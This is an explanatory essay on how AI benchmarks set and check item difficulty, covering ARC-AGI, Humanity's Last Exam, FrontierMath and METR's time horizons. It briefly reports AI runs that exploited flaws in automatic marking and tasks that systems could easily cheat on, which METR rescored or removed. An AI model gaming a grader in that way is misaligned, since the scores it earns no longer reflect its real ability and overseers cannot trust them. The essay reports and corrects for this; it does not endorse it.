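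An experiment on eight mathematics benchmarks gives some practical support for aiming at an even spread of difficulty. The researchers deleted items from each benchmark until the rest were closer to an even spread, then compared the reduced benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 with all items to 0.930 after the deletions, while deleting the same number of items at random left it at 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlations for three of the eight didn't change.

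If Rasch's model held exactly, deleting items could only lose information about ability. The gain on Minerva-Math must come from chance or from something the model leaves out, such as faulty items or a second ability that matters more at some difficulty levels.

### Gaps in the difficulty scale

The study's second number is the largest gap, the longest stretch of the 0-to-1 scale that contains no item. Suppose a system gets better only at problems within some strip of the scale. If the strip fits inside a gap, the system's chance of solving each item stays the same, so we can't detect the improvement however often we rerun the benchmark. A strip wider than the largest gap must contain at least one item, and we can detect the change by rerunning that item enough times.

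Detecting a gain on one item can take many runs. The test in the researchers' proof checks whether any single item has an unusually large gain. On a 30-item benchmark, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it guarantees an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain on one item only after about 2,900 runs of every item, before and after the change.

The first half of the theorem concerns the worst case over every possible success curve, including one that rises only inside the gap. Rasch's model rules out such a curve, because a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item. For example, removing the eight middle items from the spread benchmark leaves a gap from −0.9 to 0.9, or 0.23 of the scale, which is larger than any gap in the study. A system that improves from θ = −0.5 to θ = 0.5, entirely within this gap, still gains about 9 points, compared with 12 on the full benchmark. The standard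 error in the middle of the gap rises from 0.46 to 0.59, and about 0.05 of the increase comes from having eight fewer items.

Real success curves are less regular than Rasch's. A model might improve only within a narrow range of difficulty if it learns a technique for one kind of problem and those problems happen to be similarly difficult. This is probably uncommon, because a technique usually helps with problems of many difficulties.

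Small benchmarks also have large gaps by chance. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least 0.10, and six of those eight have 50 items or fewer. The last column below shows how large the largest gap would be, on average, if the same number of items fell at random on the scale, with one item at each end.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (school maths contest) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.11 |
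| AIME24 (harder maths contest) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 250 | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.119 | 0.14 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (rerunning published research) | 45 | 0.113 | 0.10 |

The three AIME benchmarks and CORE-Bench Hard have gaps about as large as chance would produce, and AIME26's is smaller than that. The researchers answer that a gap matters whatever its cause. That is right for someone who has to use the benchmark, but a gap caused by chance is mainly a reason to write more items. HumanEval and the logic puzzles, however, have gaps about five times the chance level.

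The researchers made their own comparison with an even random spread, allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties, and found gaps typically 3.85 times as large as the baseline. The ratio was highest for ScienceQA, at 18.8, even though the largest gap among its 4,241 items is only 0.045. A high ratio in a large benchmark can simply mean that its items thin out towards the ends of the scale. The gap estimates are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041, so the true gaps for some of the benchmarks just above 0.10 could be below it.

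### Filling the gaps

The researchers' remedy, BenchFill, uses a language model to write new items of a chosen difficulty. To fill a gap, it works towards the midpoint:

1. Take the four known items whose difficulties are closest to the midpoint.
2. Have a language model rewrite each one into four variants, given the target and a list of nearby items with their difficulties.
3. Discard any variant whose reference answer another model, GPT-5.4, judges wrong.
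4. Give the rest to the same models that calibrated the benchmark, and estimate each variant's difficulty from their results.
5. Add the variants to the pool and repeat, for up to eight rounds, then keep the one closest to the target.

One AIME25 problem asks for the expected number of regions when two perpendicular diameters and 25 random line segments divide a disk. Its difficulty was 0.750, and the target was 0.671. The variant that BenchFill kept has one diameter and eight random chords, and its estimated difficulty is 0.674. At least three people check each item before it enters the benchmark.

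On eight benchmarks, adding three items cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 32.7% on average. A simpler method that made the same number of rewrites, but picked its starting items at random and got no feedback between rounds, cut it by 17.5%. Perfect placement would have cut it by only 35.1%, because once an item splits the largest gap, the next-largest gaps take its place in the total.

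BenchFill is therefore good at hitting a target difficulty, at least when measured on twelve models. It is less clear whether the new items add as much information as ordinary ones, because they are variants of existing problems. A system that can count the regions of a disk will probably solve both versions, so the two results are not independent. This matters more for the expanded benchmarks that the researchers released, which increased AIME24 from 30 items to 50 and AMC23 from 40 to 80.

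The researchers also tested whether filling gaps helps to detect progress. They fine-tuned three models, each to improve at the difficulty of one gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26, and ran every item 32 times before and after fine-tuning. None of the three improvements was significant on the original 30 items. All three were significant when one BenchFill item was added, but none was when the added item came from the simpler method.

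The size of the gains weakens this evidence. They imply that the added item alone gained 23 successes in 32 runs in the first case, 27 in the second and all 32 in the third. In the third case, the model went from never solving the new item to always solving it, while its results on the other 30 items improved by two successes in 960 runs. The gap theorem assumes this kind of sudden, local jump, but the fine-tuning was designed to produce it, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

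## How designers choose and check difficulty: ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Before a benchmark's release, its designers have answers from at most a few current models, far too few to estimate each item's difficulty from them, so they need another way to judge which items are hard. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tested their tasks on people. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that current models got wrong, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, relied on experts' ratings.

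### What went wrong with ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid.

Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC-AGI-1 had lost range at both ends. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the 100 private tasks, but the entries together solved 49, mostly by brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues inferred that nearly half the tasks might reward computing power instead of reasoning. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 49% combines the successes of 913 teams. If each team independently had a 0.1% chance of solving a task, at least one would solve it 60% of the time.

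Able people solved over 97% of ARC-AGI's tasks without much effort, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish between them. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

Two other faults made scores hard to interpret. The public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so public scores predicted private scores poorly. Every major contest from 2020 to 2024 also used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them, each of which could have helped a team tune its program.

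### Screening tasks with human testers

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and selected them in four steps:

1. They wrote more tasks than they needed, expecting to discard many.
2. They kept a task only if at least two people solved it, or one part of it, within two attempts.
3. They removed every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved.
4. They took the share of testers who fully solved a task as its difficulty, and divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

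The two-solver rule guards against broken tasks, but it also removes some valid but hard ones. With ten testers, a task that 10% of people can solve has a 26% chance of being kept, compared with 62% for one that 20% can solve and 99% for one that half can solve. Chollet and colleagues note that the rejected tasks could be used for a harder benchmark, which they jokingly call "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme!"

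The sets' averages match to within one point, but their true averages could differ by about three, because with ten testers per task and 120 tasks per set, chance alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.2 points. Sets with equal averages can also differ in how widely their tasks vary in difficulty. A set in which 75% of people solve each task has the same average as one in which everyone solves half the tasks and 50% of people solve each of the rest.

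### A spread for people and a floor for AI

On the average final task, about 75% of people's attempts succeeded. All seven AI systems that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 scored 3% or less.

All of them therefore scored below 5% (six of the 120 tasks), the threshold under which the designers disregard scores. The best and worst systems on the list scored 3.0% and 0.9%, a gap of little more than one standard error.

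Sampling error is only part of the reason for the rule. A program that solves four tasks by a crude trick may solve the same four every time, so its score would be stable but wouldn't measure reasoning. The designers set the 5% line from experience, and no calculation shows that 4% is meaningless or that 6% is safe.

Tasks that vary in difficulty for people may not vary in difficulty for AI, because people and AI can fail for different reasons. Chollet and colleagues found that AI systems could consistently discover and apply a single rule but struggled when a task required several interacting rules, so they designed most of the new tasks around such combinations. Suppose 90% of people solve a task with two interacting rules and 30% solve one with four. A system that can't combine rules would fail both.

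In item response theory terms, each task has one difficulty b for people and another for AI systems, and the designers had mainly measured difficulty for people. Their selection rules probably increased the difference between the two. They removed the tasks that the 2020 programs had solved, which were the easiest for machines, and their guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI" favours tasks whose two difficulties differ.

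The spread of difficulty became useful later, as models improved. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined its answers using Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. A selection from ARC Prize's results for October and November 2026 shows how the three versions of the benchmark now separate models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
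|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | not listed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% | not listed |

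These models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 now span 94 points, and it separates the small models much better than ARC-AGI-1 does. It is less useful at the top, where the 4.5-point gap between GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon equals five or six tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. ARC-AGI-2 reached the wide signal bandwidth its designers wanted only about a year after release, and the best models already score near its ceiling.

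ARC Prize doubts that reasoning ability explains the whole rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that developers have probably trained their models, on purpose or not, on huge numbers of generated look-alike tasks. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that raised its score. Some exposure was to be expected, since the benchmark has a large public training set.

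### ARC-AGI-3: difficulty measured in actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It has 135 games, which ARC Prize calls environments, and each has several levels that get harder.

The designers again used people to screen candidate games. They tested 414 candidates on 486 members of the public, with ten people per candidate, and considered a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first encounter with it. They also required that a program pressing buttons at random win no more than once in 10,000 tries on any level except the easy opening ones. On the opening level of one game, random play wins once in 355 tries.

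ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical player did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. The share of players who finished ranged from 2 of 14 on one game to 10 of 10 on another. The games therefore vary widely in difficulty for people, and the public ones are easier than the rest.

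For AI, nearly everything was at the floor. Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private set at launch. Part of the reason is the scoring rule:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline (the number of actions a typical successful player needed) by the number the system used.
2. Square the result, with a cap slightly above the human level.
3. Average over the levels of a game, giving level 2 twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on. A level the system didn't finish counts as zero.
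4. Average over the games.

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. ARC Prize also stops a run after five times the human number of actions. A system that finished every level of every game just inside that limit would therefore score 4%, which would count as noise under the 5% rule from ARC-AGI-2.

The same arithmetic makes the launch scores hard to interpret. In a game with six levels, the first level has 1/21 of the weight. A system that completed only that level in every game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score 0.53%, about the same as the best launch score. Another system could get the same score by playing a few games well and failing the rest. ARC Prize squares the ratio to distinguish near-human play from much slower play. This makes sense near the top of the scale but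 leaves little room to separate weak systems.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depended as much on the harness, ARC Prize's term for the scaffold around the model, as on the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol held the best verified score on the semi-private set in July 2026, at 7.78%. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that letting the model keep its earlier reasoning, and compressing long histories, tripled its score. In one game that 8 of 11 people had finished, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

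ARC Prize then began to report two kinds of score. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, shows how the choice changes what the benchmark can distinguish:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
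|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The four settings are spread over 24 points in the expected order with the standard harness, but with the adapter they are all at the ceiling, in no particular order. The games are the same in both columns, so an item's difficulty for AI depends on both the item and the scaffold.

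The scaffold can also reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 contest GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, although it trails GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's table above, where the top scores come from the adapter. The standard harness still spreads out the best models, but its scores partly reflect how well a model manages without its usual memory.

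Systems that run under the contest's limits still have room to improve their scores on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that used an open model, ran on a single graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry, which ran on four graphics cards, scored 87.22%.

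The designers also no longer match difficulty across sets. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers made them different in kind so that training on the public games helps less. As a result, a public score predicts very little about performance on the other sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private one, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported about 99% on the public games with a purpose-built scaffold. ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

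### Humanity's Last Exam: keeping what models fail

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, written by experts in many academic subjects. The organisers first tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human review only if the models failed. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered it correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

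This filter deliberately starts a benchmark near its floor, because the models of the day have just failed every question in it. At release, every model tested on Humanity's Last Exam scored below 10%. Humanity's Last Exam warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress, which is similar to ARC-AGI-2's 5% rule.

The scores weren't exactly zero because a model's failures are partly luck. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and a model solves 600 of them 90% of the time, 300 of them half the time and 100 of them 5% of the time. We then keep the questions that it fails in one attempt, or that four equally able models all fail:

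| Chance of solving the question | Submitted | Kept after one failure | Kept after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 19 |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 81 |
| Score on a second try | | 44% | 13% |

On a second try, the model solves 44% of the questions it failed once, so passing the filter doesn't show that a question is beyond the model. Requiring four failures is a much better test, provided the models fail independently. Models often share mistakes, so the true figure for four models would lie between the two columns.

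This selection also distorts comparisons between models. The filter keeps questions that hit the blind spots of the models used for screening. A screening model can therefore look weaker than an equally able model that has different blind spots and took no part in the filtering. So small score gaps between the models that screened HLE's questions and those that didn't are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

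The filter is especially kind to wrong answer keys. A model that answers a wrongly keyed question correctly counts as failing it, so nearly all such questions get through, while most sound questions don't. If a share f of the submissions have wrong keys, and the models fail a share q of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is f/(f + (1 − f)q). With f at 5%:

| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
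|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

Removing the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of remaining questions with wrong answer keys, and stronger models raise it further. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 3,500, or 27%, of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, who would then have to catch them.

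In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted the reference answers to about 29%. It pointed out that HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers' own check found an error rate of about 18% in these subjects. By these estimates, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% or 82% on these questions. The error rate in other subjects could be quite different, since mathematical answers are easier to check.

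Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low but rose. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a benchmark called HLE-Diamond.

### FrontierMath: tiers set by experts

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write new problems whose answers a computer can check. The mathematicians rated each problem on how much background it needs and how many hours an expert would take to find the main idea and to work out the answer. Epoch AI sorted the problems into three tiers, from hard undergraduate to near research level. In 2025 it added Tier 4, which has 50 harder problems.

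Unlike a model filter, expert ratings don't depend on which models exist when the benchmark is written, and they don't favor questions with wrong answer keys. The designer can also include easier problems. The first models tested on FrontierMath, in November 2024, still solved less than 2% of the problems, so even the easiest tier was too hard to tell them apart.

How much FrontierMath scores fall from tier to tier depends on which tiers we compare. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, when prompted to use Python, solved over 32% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and over 28% of those in Tier 3. The gap should have been much larger if the tier ratings had matched difficulty for the model. Tier 4 was clearly harder. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3 and 14.6% of Tier 4. The Tier 4 score is 7 of 48 private problems, which is compatible with a true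 rate of 7% to 27%, still well below 40%. Models have since become much stronger at mathematics, so these results are evidence of how the tiers rank in difficulty, not of the best current scores.

The loose fit in the lower tiers is not surprising, because the ratings describe how hard a problem is for a human expert. A problem can get a high rating because few people know the relevant theory, but a language model may have read all of it. Scoring also depends only on the final answer, so a model that guesses the right pattern can skip the proof that makes the problem slow for a mathematician. The ratings probably match difficulty for models more closely when a problem is hard because it needs a new idea.

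Experts can also misjudge difficulty by making tasks too easy. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tests eleven systems on a new benchmark of 128 office tasks in seven suites, covering documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. Four of the suites were saturated for a group of six systems. Nearly all the spread in scores came from database work and from combining data across several spreadsheet tabs, so most of the variety in the tasks did little to separate systems. The paper therefore reports groups of systems that the test can distinguish, instead of a full ranking.

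Their document suite shows that a design detail can affect difficulty more than the subject of the task. Each question comes with a packet of about thirty pages that is guaranteed to contain the answer. In OfficeQA Pro, another benchmark of document work, systems must first find the relevant facts in a large archive of US Treasury documents, and leading systems score far lower on it.

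## Human working time as a difficulty scale: METR's time horizons

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems estimated how many hours an expert would need for each one. The evaluator METR pays people to do its tasks and records how long they take. It uses these times to measure the tasks' difficulty, so it can state an AI system's ability in hours of human work.

The result is the system's *time horizon*. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system would solve about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon is not how long the system can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

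### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR calculates a horizon in six steps:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks.
2. It hires professionals to attempt each task, typically about four attempts per task, with the same instructions and tools that the AI systems get.
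3. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Times of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours.
4. It runs the AI system six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs that exploited a flaw in the marking, and METR rescores them where necessary.
5. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Tasks from large families get less weight.
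6. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 5 is

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how fast success falls each time the task gets twice as long. Here are the success rates for an invented system with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.5:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
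|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For this system it is about 35 minutes, roughly a seventh of the 50% horizon.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

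The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### A Rasch model with the difficulties filled in

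METR's formula is close to the one used in item response theory (IRT). The logarithm of the horizon is the system's ability, θ, and the logarithm of the human time is the task's difficulty, b. METR sets b in advance from human times, whereas ordinary IRT estimates it from the systems' answers.

Using human working time as the scale gives METR a difficulty for tasks that every system solves or every system fails, where ordinary IRT would give an infinite estimate. Adding a new model doesn't change any task's difficulty. The scale is in hours, which people understand without knowing anything about the benchmark.

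In METR's published estimates, each system has its own β, whereas discrimination in IRT belongs to the item. The curves of two systems can therefore cross. Suppose system X has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1, while system Y has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.4. Y's 50% horizon is longer, but its 80% horizon is about 27 minutes, compared with about 92 minutes for X. If all systems share one β, the curves can't cross, and the formula becomes Rasch's model with known difficulties. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, confirmed an earlier finding by METR's own researchers that a shared β generally predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate ones.

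Fixing the difficulties in advance works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That isn't always true, since the AI systems of early 2025 could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that most people could solve. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good predictor overall of how hard METR's software tasks are for AI. But they also cite studies where it was a poor predictor, including METR's own attempt to extend the method to video understanding and another group's study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

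### How the longest tasks ran out

If a system solves nearly every task, its curve is still above 50% at the longest one, so its horizon estimate depends on extending the curve past the data. METR had this problem because most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, argued that solving one or two more tasks could noticeably raise a leading model's horizon, because only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. If a system's estimate depended only on 14 tasks at its horizon and β were 0.5, solving eight of them instead of seven would raise the horizon by about half. The post added that most of the tasks in this range were hacking challenges and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on for commercial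 reasons. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would make the estimates less sensitive to single tasks, but companies would still be training their models on those kinds of tasks.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or systems could easily cheat on them.

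| | Original suite (March 2025) | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with times measured on people | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 95% interval for that horizon | 1.8 to 21.1 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

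The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR said the intervals were still very wide. They narrow slowly because each task gives little information. Under IRT's formulas, with a β of 0.5, a task exactly at a system's horizon gives 0.0625 units of information about the horizon, measured in doublings. Thirty-one such tasks give a standard error of 0.72 doublings, so the 95% interval runs from about 1/2.7 of the estimate to 2.7 times the estimate. Reducing this factor from 2.7 to 1.5 would take about 180 such tasks.

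These figures count each task once, because repeating a task adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%.

The estimates for the next models were even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally and considered the suite nearly saturated. In January, before the model's release, Cotra had predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which looked much too low by March.

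The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is about the same as Opus 4.5's estimate. A task-by-task comparison might still have distinguished the two models, because much of each interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which both models share.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The upper end of the suite's signal bandwidth is therefore 16 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon grows from 5.3 to 16 hours in about seven months, so the suite would probably have needed replacing by mid-2026 even if progress had stayed on trend.

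### How the mix of tasks changes the trend

The change of suite in January also changed the apparent speed of progress. Since 2023, the best horizons had doubled every 165 days on the original suite and every 131 days on the new one. At those rates, horizons grow by factors of about 4.6 and 6.9, respectively, in one year, and about 21 and 48 in two.

The trend got steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose:

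| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR had also moved its tests to different software, but this explains only a small part of the change. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, the horizons were nearly the same. o3's was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two trends are based on somewhat different sets of models.

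The new doubling time is inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result would vary if METR replaced every task, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

The time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 on both suites. But METR didn't retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old estimates in both calculations, which partly explains why the two figures agree.

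### The update of November 2026

METR published the next version of its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities, which could speed up AI research itself, "are getting harder to measure".

The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier suites, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about two and a half times the 16-hour limit of the January suite.

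Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is 21 days shorter than the January suite's figure for the period since 2023. This difference doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because the change of suite in January alone had shortened the doubling time by 34 days. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months, not the four months that some news reports compare with the new figure. Four months is closer to the rate since 2023 on the January suite.

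METR also included two tasks that call for judgment. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached the grade "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Judgment tasks are important for predicting whether AI could automate research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. The computer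 scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

The same features make judgment tasks hard to use in a benchmark. People have to mark the results, and their disagreements add noise. Speed matters less when judging whether a research idea is good, so human time is a less natural measure of difficulty. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve.

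Measuring longer tasks is also getting harder because timing people on them takes so much labor. If four people each attempted 30 tasks of 40 hours, the work would take 4,800 hours, more than two years for one full-time employee. Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates, and difficulty is least certain for the longest tasks, the ones that can separate the strongest models.

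### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all systems. Their fuller version, an IRT model, also lets a task's difficulty differ from what its human time predicts, and tasks in the same family tend to differ in the same direction.

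The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat because tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

In an invented example of the flat stretch's effect, a system solves 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is about 8 minutes. A slightly better version solves 54% and 50%, so its horizon is 30 minutes, almost four times as long. Where difficulty rises steadily with a β of 0.5, the same improvement in log-odds would lengthen the horizon by about 12%.

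To check that the curve did more than fit existing data better, the researchers left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the systems' results on them. Their models beat the straight line on all twelve measures of prediction quality. The gains came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was within the noise. METR's researchers had tried flexible curves earlier without beating the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each system, which leaves less data for each one.

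The flat stretch probably also explains part of the instability in METR's estimates for GPT-4. Both versions had horizons between 3 and 9 minutes, where a small difference in the results can change the horizon a lot. Both estimates shifted by a third or more when METR changed the suite, and they contributed to the steeper trend in January.

For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that the abilities their model estimates, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore shows well how abilities have grown on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are less accurate for models of the GPT-4 period.

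The longest tasks in the January suite take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with human time beyond that. The curve could have another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks, where horizons would rise sharply with little real progress, or a steep one, where real progress would barely lengthen them. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every new suite, since neither case would be visible in METR's straight line.

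### Errors in the human times

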